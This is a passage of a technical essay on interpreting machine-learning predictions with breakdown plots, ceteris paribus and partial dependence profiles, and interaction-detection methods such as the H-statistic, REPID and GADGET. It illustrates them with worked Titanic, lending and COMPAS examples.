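To see how often additive explanations might mislead, Gosiewska and Biecek applied iBreakDown to 28 data sets. They trained four models on each and explained 50 predictions per model, or 5,600 in total. One model was a random forest, and the others were gradient-boosted trees with a maximum depth of one, two or three. The paper's text puts the share of explanations with at least one interaction at about 71%. A recount of its printed tables gives about half that figure:

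| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, depth 1 | 205 | 14.6% |
| Gradient boosting, depth 2 | 466 | 33.3% |
| Gradient boosting, depth 3 | 650 | 46.4% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51.1% |

The total is 2,036 of 5,600, or 36.4%. The paper concludes that the method detected interactions in the majority of explanations, but in the printed tables it did so only for the random forests, and by a small margin. The source of the 71% is unclear.

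Neither figure is the share of predictions that interactions affect, because iBreakDown merges two features only if their interaction scores higher than each feature's separate effect and higher than any competing pair. For example, Johnny D's age and fare interact strongly but don't share a bar. Many of the explanations that count as free of interactions probably still depend on the order of the features.

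The result for depth 1 is odd for another reason. A tree of depth one tests a single feature, so a sum of such trees is an additive model and should have no interactions. In 20 of the 28 data sets, its explanations contain none. Four data sets account for 192 of the 205 explanations that do contain interactions. In spambase, a junk email data set and one of those four, all 50 explanations of the depth-1 model contain four or more interactions. The random forest for the same data could learn interactions, yet 47 of its 50 explanations contain none.

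If the output is exactly additive, correlation between the features cannot produce an interaction in Gosiewska and Biecek's algorithm, although they give it as the cause. Fixing feature i in every row changes the average by g_i(x*_i) minus the mean of g_i, and fixing j changes it by the corresponding amount for j. Fixing both changes it by the sum of these amounts, so the interaction is zero however strongly i and j are correlated. The paper's formulas average only over the cases that really have the fixed value, which could let correlation produce an apparent interaction, but the published code overwrites the value in every row.

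The output scale is a more likely cause, though this is an inference that the paper does not test. Gradient boosting for classification usually adds up log-odds, so converting the total to a probability can create interactions. The example on ModelOriented's help page shows this with a logistic regression that has no interaction terms. For a 42-year-old man with a £7.11 ticket, iBreakDown gives fare and gender a shared bar of −0.125. The example's settings multiply every pair's score by 500, so the interaction may be small, but it is not zero, because multiplying zero by 500 would still give zero.

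The conversion can also create interactions large enough to appear without such a setting. For example, suppose nearly all the reference cases for the earlier two-feature model, with log-odds of −4 + 2a + 2b, have both features off. For a case with both on, each feature alone raises the average probability by about 0.101, and the two together raise it by about 0.482. The interaction is about 0.280, well above either separate effect, so iBreakDown would merge the pair by default.

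Rerunning the benchmark on log-odds would test the explanation. If the conversion to probabilities causes the interactions, the depth-1 models should then have none, apart from rounding errors.

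## How the three plots are related and why they can disagree

In Johnny D's breakdown plot, setting everyone's age to 8 raises the forest's average prediction from 0.235 to 0.505. The partial dependence (PD) curve for age is also 0.505 at age 8, because the software does the same calculation for both. A few identities like this connect the numbers in all three plots and explain most of the cases in which the plots seem to contradict one another.

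### The first bar and the last bar

With only feature j fixed at the case's own value, x*_j, the average prediction is the height of the PD curve for j at that value. A feature that comes first in a breakdown therefore contributes

first-place contribution of j = PD_j(x*_j) − baseline

For Johnny D's age this is 0.505 − 0.235 = +0.270, the bar in his plot.

Just before the last step of a breakdown, every row is a copy of the case except in feature j, which still has the values z₁, …, zₙ from the reference data. The prediction for row i is then the height of the case's own ceteris paribus (CP) profile, h, at zᵢ. Fixing feature j moves the average from the mean of these heights to the case's actual prediction:

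last-place contribution of j = f(x*) − [h(z₁) + … + h(zₙ)] / n

The last bar in a breakdown plot equals the height of the dot that marks the real case on that variable's ceteris paribus profile, minus the profile's average height. Henry's profile for gender has only two points, 0.246 for a man and about 0.920 for a woman. Women made up 22% of the people aboard, so the profile's average height is about 0.394. Gender would therefore contribute about −0.148 (0.246 − 0.394) if it came last, compared with −0.125 if it came first.

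The baseline averages over real people, so it can differ from the average height of the PD curve, and the first bar can't always be read as the distance from that average height. In the earlier example with Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora, the PD curve has an average height of 0.4625 over their actual ages, while the baseline is 0.425. They differ because age and sex interact in that model and the only child is a girl.

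The identities are exact only if the plots use the same output scale, the same reference data and the same way of averaging. If the software averages the PD curve over a sample of 100 people and the breakdown over all 2,207, the numbers will differ slightly.

### Interactions explain the gap

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) call a feature's contribution when it comes first in the order its "pure" effect, its contribution when it comes last its "full" effect, and its Shapley value a "partial" effect. They prove that when two of these measures use the same averaging, any difference between them comes from interactions that involve the feature.

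A small example from Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, shows how this works. A model with two features has a baseline of 5. Its average output is 10 with the first feature fixed, 3 with the second fixed and 12 with both fixed. The separate effects are +5 and −2, which would give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 if the model were additive. The actual output is 12, so the interaction is +4. The contributions follow from these four numbers:

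| | Placed first | Placed last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 10 − 5 = +5 | 12 − 3 = +9 | +7 |
| Second feature | 3 − 5 = −2 | 12 − 10 = +2 | 0 |

In a breakdown plot, moving either of two interacting features from first to last in the order adds their whole interaction to that feature's contribution. The feature's Shapley value includes half of the interaction. If a model has only pairwise interactions, a feature's Shapley value is exactly halfway between its first-place and last-place contributions. Interactions among three or more features can move the Shapley value away from that midpoint.

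The second feature has a Shapley value of zero, although it affects the output in both positions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a main effect of +0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4 cancel. One remedy, recommended by Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, is to report every main effect and interaction separately. This describes the model completely, but the Titanic forest would need 128 terms, including the constant. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, considers the Shapley value the most complete summary of a model, but concedes that users can find it hard to interpret.

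The interaction score in iBreakDown also consists of PD values. It is the height of the two-feature PD surface at the case's values, minus the heights of the two single curves, plus the baseline. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)* lists the average predictions needed to check this for Johnny D's fare and class:

0.333 − 0.379 − 0.420 + 0.235 = −0.231

An analyst who has the PD curves and surfaces can therefore calculate these scores for any case without running the model again, if the grids include that case's values.

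### A steep profile beside a tiny bar

Suppose a lender's model predicts the probability of repayment from income alone, as 0.10 plus 0.01 for every £1,000. Three applicants earn £20,000, £40,000 and £60,000, so their predictions are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and the baseline (the average prediction) is 0.50. The middle applicant's CP profile rises from 0.30 to 0.70 over this range, but her breakdown bar for income is zero because her prediction equals the baseline.

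Both plots are correct. Her bar is zero because her income is average for the reference data. With only one feature there can be no interaction, so the order of the features can't cause this disagreement.

Henry's plots show something similar. His CP profiles for age and for the number of siblings or spouses vary about equally, with oscillation scores of 0.167 and 0.169. But in his breakdown, age contributes −0.125 and siblings or spouses only −0.032. Most people aboard had no siblings or spouse with them, so setting this feature to Henry's value of zero changes few rows.

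A breakdown plot can also show a large bar for a variable whose ceteris paribus profile is flat around the observed value. If a model gives every child under 13 a probability of 0.90 and everyone else 0.20, and a tenth of the reference cases are children, the baseline (the average prediction) is 0.27. An eight-year-old gets an age bar of +0.63, yet the prediction would be the same at any age from 0 to 12.

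### A rising average beside a falling profile

The next example involves an interaction between two features. A different lender's model predicts the probability of repayment from the length of the loan and the applicant's type of employment.

| Applicant | Employment | Actual loan | Prediction with short loan | Prediction with long loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | salaried | short | 0.40 | 0.60 |
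| Bruno | salaried | short | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chloe | salaried | long | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| David | self-employed | long | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.475 | 0.575 |

The PD curve rises by 0.10 from short to long loans, while David's CP profile falls by 0.20. The breakdown plot can agree with either direction, depending on the order of the features. Its baseline is the average of the four actual predictions, 0.475. If loan length comes first in David's breakdown, it contributes the PD value at his loan length minus the baseline, which is 0.575 − 0.475 = +0.10. If it comes last, it contributes his prediction minus the average height of his CP profile, which is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. Loan length's Shapley value for David is zero.

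David's bar can thus be positive, negative or absent, depending on the method. His CP profile is the right plot for seeing what the model would predict for him with a shorter loan. The PD curve shows how the average prediction would change under a policy, such as giving everyone a long loan. If moving a feature from first to last in the breakdown order changes the sign of its bar, the analyst should draw both the CP profile and the PD curve before describing the feature's effect.

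### A side-by-side comparison

The numbers of model calls below are for the Titanic forest, with 2,207 reference cases, seven features and a grid of 101 ages.

| | CP profile | PD profile | Breakdown plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How would this prediction change if one feature changed? | How would the average prediction change if one feature changed for everyone? | Why does this prediction differ from the average? |
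| Scope | One case, many values of one feature | All reference cases, many values of one feature | One case, its own values of all features |
| Reference data needed | None, except to choose the grid | Yes | Yes |
| Units | Model output, such as a probability | Average model output | Changes in average model output |
| Parts add up to the prediction | No | No | Yes, together with the baseline |
| Treatment of interactions | Keeps the other features at the case's values | Averages over the other features | Gives each interaction to whichever of its features comes last |
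| Model calls | 101 for age | 222,907 for age | 17,656 for all seven features in a given order |

Exact Shapley values for all seven features take about 282,000 calls.

### An order of work

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, argue that each explanation leads to questions that readers can answer with another kind of plot. They write formal rules for which plot may follow which, and illustrate them with a model that estimates footballers' values from data on the game FIFA 20. The model estimates Cristiano Ronaldo's value at €38 million. A breakdown or Shapley plot shows that his reactions and ball control raise the estimate most, and that only his age lowers it. His CP profile for age varies more than threefold between its extremes. A histogram shows that most players in the data are younger than Ronaldo, so the model may be unreliable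 around his age. The PD curve falls about fivefold with age, which confirms that the pattern is general, and a plot of actual values against age lets readers compare the pattern with the data.

For one person's prediction, a similar sequence works well, with some additions that follow from the identities:

1. Draw the breakdown first, because it covers every feature in one plot. Compute it in several orders, or show the range over orders, to find the bars that depend on interactions.
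2. Draw CP profiles for the features with the largest bars, and also for those with high oscillation scores. The second group catches features like the middle applicant's income, which matter but have an average value.
3. Check how many similar cases the data contain before interpreting any part of a profile far from the dot.
4. Add the PD curve to each profile. If the shapes differ, the person's other features change the effect, and a two-feature profile may show which one is responsible.

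An audit of a whole model should start with its errors, since explaining a model that predicts badly is of little use. The next step is to rank the features over the whole data set. Baniecki and colleagues describe a ranking that averages the absolute size of each feature's Shapley values so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. The analyst can then draw PD curves for the top-ranked features, with a sample of individual profiles behind them. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend individual curves for checking whether an average effect applies to particular patients, but warn that too many overlapping lines become unreadable.

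Breakdowns come last in an audit. They are most useful for cases with large errors or with profiles that differ from the average. Starting with a handful of breakdowns would be risky because their bars depend heavily on which people the analyst chose.

### Does seeing more plots help?

Baniecki and colleagues tested their approach on 30 people with some training in data science. The participants audited a random forest that predicts acute kidney injury in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The model was trained on data from 390 patients at a Polish hospital. Participants judged whether the model's predicted class was correct for each of 12 patients, and it was wrong for six of them. They answered first after seeing a breakdown plot, again after seeing a CP profile for the feature with the largest contribution, and a third time after seeing Shapley values and a second CP profile. They could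 consult global plots, including PD curves, throughout.

| | Breakdown only | Plus one CP profile | Plus Shapley values and another CP profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| "Definitely" answers | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

Most of the improvement came with the first CP profile. Some of it came from people being more willing to answer, since "I don't know" counted as incorrect and fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. Accuracy among people who gave an answer also rose, from about 60% to 69%.

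Everyone saw the same sequence of plots, and no group simply reconsidered the first one, so the study can't separate the value of the extra plots from the value of a second and third look. Baniecki and colleagues also selected the patients whose explanations three experts had agreed on most, so the results may not carry over to more ambiguous cases. The researchers describe their target group as data science practitioners, but 17 of the 31 people who completed the questionnaire were third-year undergraduates.

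More plots sometimes made people more confident without making them right. For the eighth patient, the number of "definitely" answers rose from 6 to 13 after the first CP profile, but only two of the 30 participants were correct, so at least 11 of those 13 were wrong. For the twelfth patient, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% with the first CP profile, then fell to 33% with the final set. Of the 21 people who answered a question about drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many explanations.

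### How people without training read the plots

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six kinds of explanation in surveys of 438 people, mostly not experts. The model recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. The average comprehension score was 23.9 with CP profiles and 39.7 with SHAP waterfall plots, which look like breakdown plots but show Shapley values. With CP profiles, participants also noticed the least bias and trusted the model most. In a follow-up experiment, adding explicit feature effects to the CP plots improved comprehension and slightly reduced trust.

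The comprehension scores are unfair to CP profiles. Participants had to name the most important feature and the features that pushed the prediction up or down, which a waterfall plot shows directly. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that CP profiles are not designed to show importance. They taught participants to estimate it from how much each curve varied, but scored the answers against SHAP's ranking of features. The two rankings can differ, as Henry's siblings-or-spouses feature shows, so someone who read the curves correctly could still be marked wrong. The finding about trust is harder to dismiss, because a plot that makes an unfair model look trustworthy is a problem whatever its designers intended.

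Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested whether people recognise questions that a plot can't answer. They first interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine used the slope or shape of the CP curves to rank the features by their effect on the current score, and assumed that one applicant's curves applied to others. Four made the opposite mistake with Shapley bars, using a negative bar to infer how the score would change if the feature increased or decreased.

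Showing several explanations together did not reliably correct these errors. One participant ranked the features from the CP curves, saw a similar ranking in the Shapley bars, and took the agreement as proof that the method was sound. This suggests that a dashboard is not enough for the general public. It doesn't contradict the kidney study, because those participants had more training and a different task.

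In an online experiment with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues included questions whose correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only the plot and a brief note about it recognised 28.7% of these questions for Shapley bars and 16.4% for CP curves. The figures were 49.7% and 34.3% for people who had first practised with a chatbot that explained why a plot couldn't answer a question, and 65.7% and 60.6% when the chatbot also provided a plot that could answer it. The chatbot was not available during the test.

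## Finding interactions that an average curve hides

A partial dependence (PD) profile can be flat because the model ignores the feature, or because the feature raises the output for some cases and lowers it for others by about the same amount. An analyst who looks only at PD profiles can't tell which, and could discard a feature that strongly affects every prediction.

### A flat average of steep curves

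Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate this cancellation with simulated data. They drew 1,000 cases with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and computed the outcome as

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

The term 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The slope of X₂ is therefore +5 for about half the cases and −5 for the rest. A gradient boosting model trained on these data had a nearly flat PD profile for X₂. The individual curves form a large X shape, with about half rising steadily and half falling.

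The PD profile for X₃ is flat as well. When X₃ crosses zero, the outcome changes by 10X₂, which is positive for half the cases and negative for the other half. Only X₁ has a sloping PD profile in the true formula. Moving X₁ across its whole range changes the outcome by 0.4, while the same move in X₂ changes it by 10, so a ranking by PD profiles would put the least important feature first.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a clinical trial. They modelled the depression scores of 156 patients after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PD profile for treatment was flat, but switching the treatment in a patient's record changed the predicted score by up to three points in either direction, a range they call highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

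### The spread of centred curves

In an additive model, all the ceteris paribus (CP) profiles for a feature are parallel, so they coincide once the analyst centres them. To measure how far a model departs from this, the analyst subtracts from each person's profile its own mean height, which gives a centred curve cᵢ(z), and calculates the standard deviation of these curves at each value z:

spread(z) = √{ ([c₁(z) − c̄(z)]² + … + [cₙ(z) − c̄(z)]²) / n }

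Here c̄(z) is the average of the centred curves. Heiß and colleagues note that this spread comes only from interactions that involve the plotted feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) takes the root mean square of the spread over the feature's range, which gives one score in the units of the output. For X₂ in the formula above, the centred curves are 5z and −5z, so the spread is 5|z| and the score is about 2.9, although the PD profile is flat.

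The spread doesn't reliably show where in the range an interaction occurs. In this example it is zero at z = 0 only because the centred lines cross there, even though their slopes differ by 10 everywhere. Derivative curves show the location better. For X₃, Goldstein and colleagues' derivative curves differ only in a narrow band around zero, where the formula jumps.

The spread also doesn't show which other feature is involved. The curves for X₂ would form the same X shape if the slope depended on the sign of X₁ instead of the sign of X₃. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out that the curves also don't show whether the model adds or multiplies its features, or how the interaction came to be hidden. Like any interaction, the spread depends on the output scale.

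A wide spread between patients' curves is also weak evidence that an interaction exists in the population. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the differences can come from noise, overfitting or limited data. This doesn't matter if we only want to know how a particular model behaves, because an interaction the model learned from noise still affects its predictions. But to tell whether the interaction exists in the population, we need to know how much spread to expect without one.

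Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this:

1. Fit a model in which the feature cannot interact with the others, and keep its errors.
2. Make artificial outcomes by adding those errors, reshuffled or with random signs, to its predictions.
3. Train the original kind of model on the artificial outcomes and plot its curves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real plot among them.
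5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the real plot to pick the one that looks different.

If there were no interaction, the viewer would pick the real plot only one time in 20. In the depression trial, the real plot stands out clearly. In a neural network that predicts white wine quality, the curves for acidity also differ, but the real plot is easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, so the evidence for an interaction is much weaker.

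### Grouping and clustering the curves

If the analyst suspects that a particular feature interacts with the plotted one, the simplest check is to average the curves separately for each value of the suspected feature. *Partial-dependence Profiles* does this for age and gender in the Titanic forest, where the women's curve is flatter than the men's. Only a difference in shape suggests an interaction. When the same chapter groups the Warsaw apartments by district, the curve for the city centre is far above the others, but all the curves are roughly parallel. District therefore has a large effect on the predicted price without noticeably changing the effect of construction year or floor area.

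Grouped curves can suggest an interaction with the wrong variable, because the groups may differ in other ways. Suppose a model's prediction falls by 0.20 between childhood and adulthood for passengers and doesn't change for crew. If all the women are passengers and half the men are crew, the women's curve falls by 0.20 and the men's by 0.10, even if the model doesn't use gender. Nearly all the Titanic's crew were men, so part of the difference between the textbook's two curves could come from crew membership rather than gender.

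An analyst who doesn't have a particular interacting variable in mind can use an algorithm to group the curves by similarity. In the chapter's example of 100 people on the Titanic, the age profiles form three clusters. In one, predicted survival drops substantially below the age of 18. In another, it declines almost in a straight line, and in the third, it hardly changes with age. The plot doesn't show who belongs to each cluster, so the analyst still has to compare the clusters by gender, class and other features.

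A clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not the curves fall into natural groups. The chapter also divides construction-year profiles into three clusters, and all three averages are U-shaped, so there is little sign of an interaction. Centring the curves first helps, because otherwise the algorithm may separate parallel curves that differ only in height.

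### Two-feature surfaces

A two-feature PD surface avoids the problem with grouped curves by setting both features for everyone:

PD(z, w) = average prediction with feature j set to z and feature k set to w in every row

For age and gender, this gives one age curve with all 2,207 people set to "female" and another with all of them set to "male". Both curves average over the same mix of classes, fares and ports. If they aren't parallel, the model has an interaction that involves both age and gender. In the example where age matters only for passengers, the two curves would be identical.

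On a heat map of two numerical features, their separate effects can make an interaction hard to see. It helps to subtract the two single PD curves from the surface, as iBreakDown does when it scores a pair of features for one case. If the features don't interact, the resulting map has a single colour.

Computing a partial dependence surface on a grid of 101 ages by 101 fares requires about 22.5 million predictions from the Titanic forest, while a 20-by-20 grid requires under 900,000. The surface also averages over the other five features, so effects can cancel in it as they do in a single curve.

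### The H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a score in 2008 for ranking pairs of features without looking at every surface. Their H-statistic measures how much of the variation in a two-feature surface remains after subtracting the two single PD curves. All three functions are first centred to average zero over the reference data:

H² = sum over cases of [PD(z, w) − PD_j(z) − PD_k(w)]² / sum over cases of PD(z, w)²

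Here z and w are each case's own values. The lender's model with four applicants, from the comparison of the three plots, is small enough to work through by hand. It has only two features, so the surface is the model itself.

| Applicant | Surface, centred | Loan length, centred | Employment, centred | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | −0.075 | −0.050 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Bruno | −0.075 | −0.050 | −0.025 | 0 |
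| Chloe | +0.125 | +0.050 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| David | +0.025 | +0.050 | +0.075 | −0.100 |

The squared remainders add up to 0.0200 and the squared surface values to 0.0275, so H² is 0.73. The two separate curves therefore miss most of the variation in the model's predictions. Some software may report the square root instead, which is 0.85 here.

Another version of the statistic measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together. Apart from a constant, its numerator adds up the squared gaps between each person's centred profile and the centred PD profile, measured at that person's own value of the feature. It is therefore another measure of the spread of the centred curves, and like the spread, it doesn't identify which other feature is involved in the interaction.

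The main weakness of H is its denominator, which includes the separate effects of the two features. Take the function ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Then

H² = c² / (a² + b² + c²)

With a, b and c all equal to 1, H² is 0.33. If a and b fall to 0.1, H² rises to 0.98, although the interaction is as strong as before. If a and b are zero, H² is 1 even for a negligible interaction, such as c = 0.01.

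Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) confirmed this problem in simulations in *REPID*. In one, the H-statistic was close to 1 for two pairs of features, although one interaction was twice as strong as the other. A correlation of about 0.9 between two interacting features also lowered their H-statistic. A simple remedy for the denominator is to omit it and report the typical size of the remainder. For the four applicants, this is √(0.0200/4), or about 0.07. It is in units of probability, so a reader can judge whether it matters.

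There is also no agreed value above which H counts as high. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), Herbinger, Wright and colleagues found H values above zero even for a feature that had no influence on the outcome.

### Splitting the data into regions

Regional methods look for the partner feature automatically. They split the data into parts where the curves are nearly parallel, then draw one average curve for each part.

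*VINE* (Britton, 2019) first groups CP profiles with similar slopes, then finds the single rule, such as "temperature above 20", that best separates each cluster from the rest. It merges clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction and have nearly the same threshold. On three data sets, the feature in a cluster's rule was among the three that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature, according to the H-statistic, 60% to 66% of the time. Features picked at random would have been among those three 23% to 30% of the time.

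A weakness of this approach is that it forms the clusters before checking whether any simple rule describes them. The rules can also overlap, so that a case matches two of them, or none. REPID avoids both problems by searching for the rules directly:

1. Compute everyone's CP profile for the chosen feature and centre each one on its own mean.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold, divide the people into two groups.
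3. In each group, add up the squared distances between the centred curves and the group's average curve.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total.
5. Repeat within each group until a further split brings too little improvement or the groups become too small.

REPID grows a decision tree in the ordinary way, except that it chooses splits to make the curves in each group similar, instead of the outcomes. It scores each split by the share of the curves' original squared spread that the split removes. In one simulation by Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, a feature interacted with two others, which accounted for 80% and 20% of the squared spread of its curves under the true formula. For a random forest trained on the data, REPID attributed 83.5% to the first and 14% to the second, and left 2.5% unexplained.

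They also applied REPID to age on the Titanic, using a forest of their own trained on 891 passengers. These are the shares of the squared spread that each partner removed:

| Partner of age | Share of squared spread removed |
|---|---|
| Sex | 28% |
| Class | 17% |
| Fare | 13% |
| Port of embarkation | 6% |
| Total | 64% |

The regional curves differ in ways that the single average hides. For women who paid a high fare or travelled in first or second class, predicted survival is high at every age. For women in the lower class with cheap tickets, it falls with age. For men in second and third class, it drops steeply from birth until between 20 and 30. The remaining 36% of the squared spread lies within the regions, so even the regional curves don't describe everyone well.

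REPID finds different regions for each feature, which is awkward for an analyst who wants to understand several features together. GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds up the squared distances for a set of features and finds one set of regions for all of them. It also works with accumulated local effects and Shapley values.

One test applied GADGET to a model of COMPAS scores, which US courts have used to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. GADGET divided 3,373 defendants into four regions by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the squared spread. On average, the model gave African-American defendants a slightly higher risk than white defendants. The gap seemed especially large among people over 32 with more prior crimes and people under 32 with fewer, which a single average would have hidden.

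### Recent tools for regional curves

More regions make an explanation more accurate but harder to read, so it's useful to know how much accuracy each split adds. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python package that measures this, which they expanded considerably in 2026. The package adds up the curves to make a simple approximation of the model, then calculates how much of the variance in the model's predictions this approximation reproduces.

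In their example, a neural network predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather. One PD profile per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance. The hour of the day has the largest spread, and the most useful split for it separates working days, which have two commuting peaks, from other days, which have a single leisure peak. After further splits by temperature and year, the regional curves for the hour add 18.7 percentage points. Regional curves for temperature add another 1.1, for a total of 90.2% (the figures are rounded).

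The package also rejects splits that repeat what another split has already explained. Separate regions for the working-day feature would add 5.5 points on their own, but they add nothing once the curves for the hour are in place, because both describe the same interaction. This is better than judging each feature separately, which would make one interaction look like two.

Gkolemis and colleagues found that other libraries offered little support for regional curves as of July 2026. DALEX, for example, can draw a separate PD profile for each group the analyst defines, but it doesn't search for the groups.

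Herbinger and colleagues extended the idea further in *GRANITE*, published in January 2026. The method searches for regions where different explanation methods agree, by reducing feature interactions, feature dependence, or both. In one example, the model is 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, and X₂ is either −1 or 1. The contribution of X₁ averages zero when X₁ comes first in a breakdown, but is 3X₁X₂ when X₁ comes last. Within the region where X₂ = 1, the contribution is 3X₁ in both positions.

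### Interactions that the searches miss or invent

Most of these methods can miss interactions among three or more features. In the model x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with each feature equally likely to be −1 or 1, every one-feature PD profile and every two-feature surface is flat. Half the CP profiles for x₁ rise and half fall, which shows that x₁ interacts with something. But splitting the cases by x₂ or x₃ alone leaves the same mixture in each group. The rising and falling curves separate only after both splits, so a search that stops when a single split brings no improvement will never separate them.

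GADGET's search works better when each split helps on its own. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues simulated interactions of up to four features where this was the case, and GADGET's first split was correct in all 30 repetitions. With PD profiles, it made the correct second-level splits in 90% of the repetitions for XGBoost and in 63% to 73% for a random forest.

Small groups are also easy to miss. If a feature raises the prediction by 0.50 for 1% of the cases and has no effect on the rest, the average rises by only 0.005. The variance of these changes is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.50², or about 0.0025, the same as if two equal halves of the data differed by only 0.10. On the Titanic list, 1% is about 22 people. REPID's Titanic example requires at least 30 people per group, so its search couldn't give these 22 a region of their own. A plot of all the individual curves might still show them as a thin bundle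 away from the others.

The opposite danger is finding a split by chance. The search tries every threshold of every feature, so some split will nearly always reduce the spread a little, even if the differences between curves are noise. Correlated features make this worse. In one simulation, features x₁ and x₂ interact, while x₃ has a separate effect and is strongly correlated with x₂. GADGET split on x₃ as well, and sometimes on a fourth feature that had no effect.

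Herbinger, Wright and colleagues therefore add a check called PINT. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which destroys any real relationship between features and outcomes but leaves the correlations between features intact, then retrains the model and measures the spread of each feature's curves. After 100 or 200 repetitions, a feature passes only if its original spread is larger than in about 95% of the shuffled versions. When they applied PINT first, GADGET split only on x₁ and x₂. In a junk email data set with 57 features, dropping those with little spread left 30, of which 12 passed PINT.

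PINT is meant as a detection procedure, not a formal statistical test, and it can produce too many false positives when features depend strongly on one another. It also requires retraining the model many times, so an analyst who can only query a finished model cannot use it. A partial substitute is to find the regions using half of the reference data and measure how much of the spread they remove in the other half. This guards against splits that fit only the cases used in the search, but not against interactions that the model learned from noise.

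## Correlated features and impossible cases

When the software computes the partial dependence (PD) of the Titanic forest at age 8, about 40% of the records in the average describe eight-year-old stokers, stewards and deckhands. Johnny D's breakdown starts from the same average, so its largest bar, +0.270 for age, also depends on these records. His ceteris paribus (CP) profile for class includes an eight-year-old engineer.

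All three plots, as software usually computes them, change one feature without changing the others that normally vary with it. When features are correlated, the model therefore has to extrapolate to combinations that are rare or absent in its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Testing the effect of pregnancy this way evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

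### Four models that agree on every real case

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data. Half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The Titanic list comes close to this with crew membership and a fare of zero. Four different models make identical predictions for every real case:

| Model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1), never seen | (1, 0), never seen |
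|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These models give the same outputs on any data from the same population, but their plots for x₁ differ. The PD value at x₁ = 1 averages the outputs for (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the value at x₁ = 0 averages those for (0, 0) and (0, 1). Half of each average comes from a case that never occurs. The table also shows the CP profile and the breakdown for the case (1, 1), whose prediction of 1 is 0.5 above the baseline in every model.

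| Model | PD, from x₁ = 0 to 1 | CP profile of (1, 1), from x₁ = 0 to 1 | Contribution of x₁ if first | Contribution of x₁ if last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

In each breakdown, x₂ gets whatever remains of the 0.5. The Shapley values for the AND and OR models are 0.25 for each feature.

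Every entry correctly describes its model, but the data give no reason to prefer one model to another. The rows differ only because the models make different predictions for the two impossible cases. The interaction in the AND and OR models also comes entirely from those predictions, so no real case could confirm or refute it.

A random forest would probably mix these rules. If each tree makes a single split, and half the trees use x₁ and half use x₂, the forest returns 0.5 for both impossible cases. Its PD curve for x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.75. An analyst might read this as a moderate effect of x₁, although it only reflects how often the trees split on x₁ instead of the identical column x₂.

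### What models return where they have no data

Hooker and Mentch tested a less extreme correlation, about 0.9, between two features. They simulated 100 data sets of 200 cases each, in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise and did not depend on x₂. They then trained random forests and neural networks on these data sets.

Where there were data, x₂ barely affected the forests' predictions. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both features. A tree assigns every possible case to one of its end groups, and a group that extends into an empty corner contains training cases only from elsewhere. For a case with high x₁ and low x₂, one tree may predict the average outcome of training cases where both features are high, and another the average of cases where both are low. The forest combines these predictions, so x₂ appears to matter.

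The neural networks' predictions away from the data varied greatly from one training run to the next, so a single network's curve could rise or fall there by chance. Linear regression recovers the right slopes in such simulations however strongly the features are correlated, because the true relationship is linear and the model therefore extrapolates correctly.

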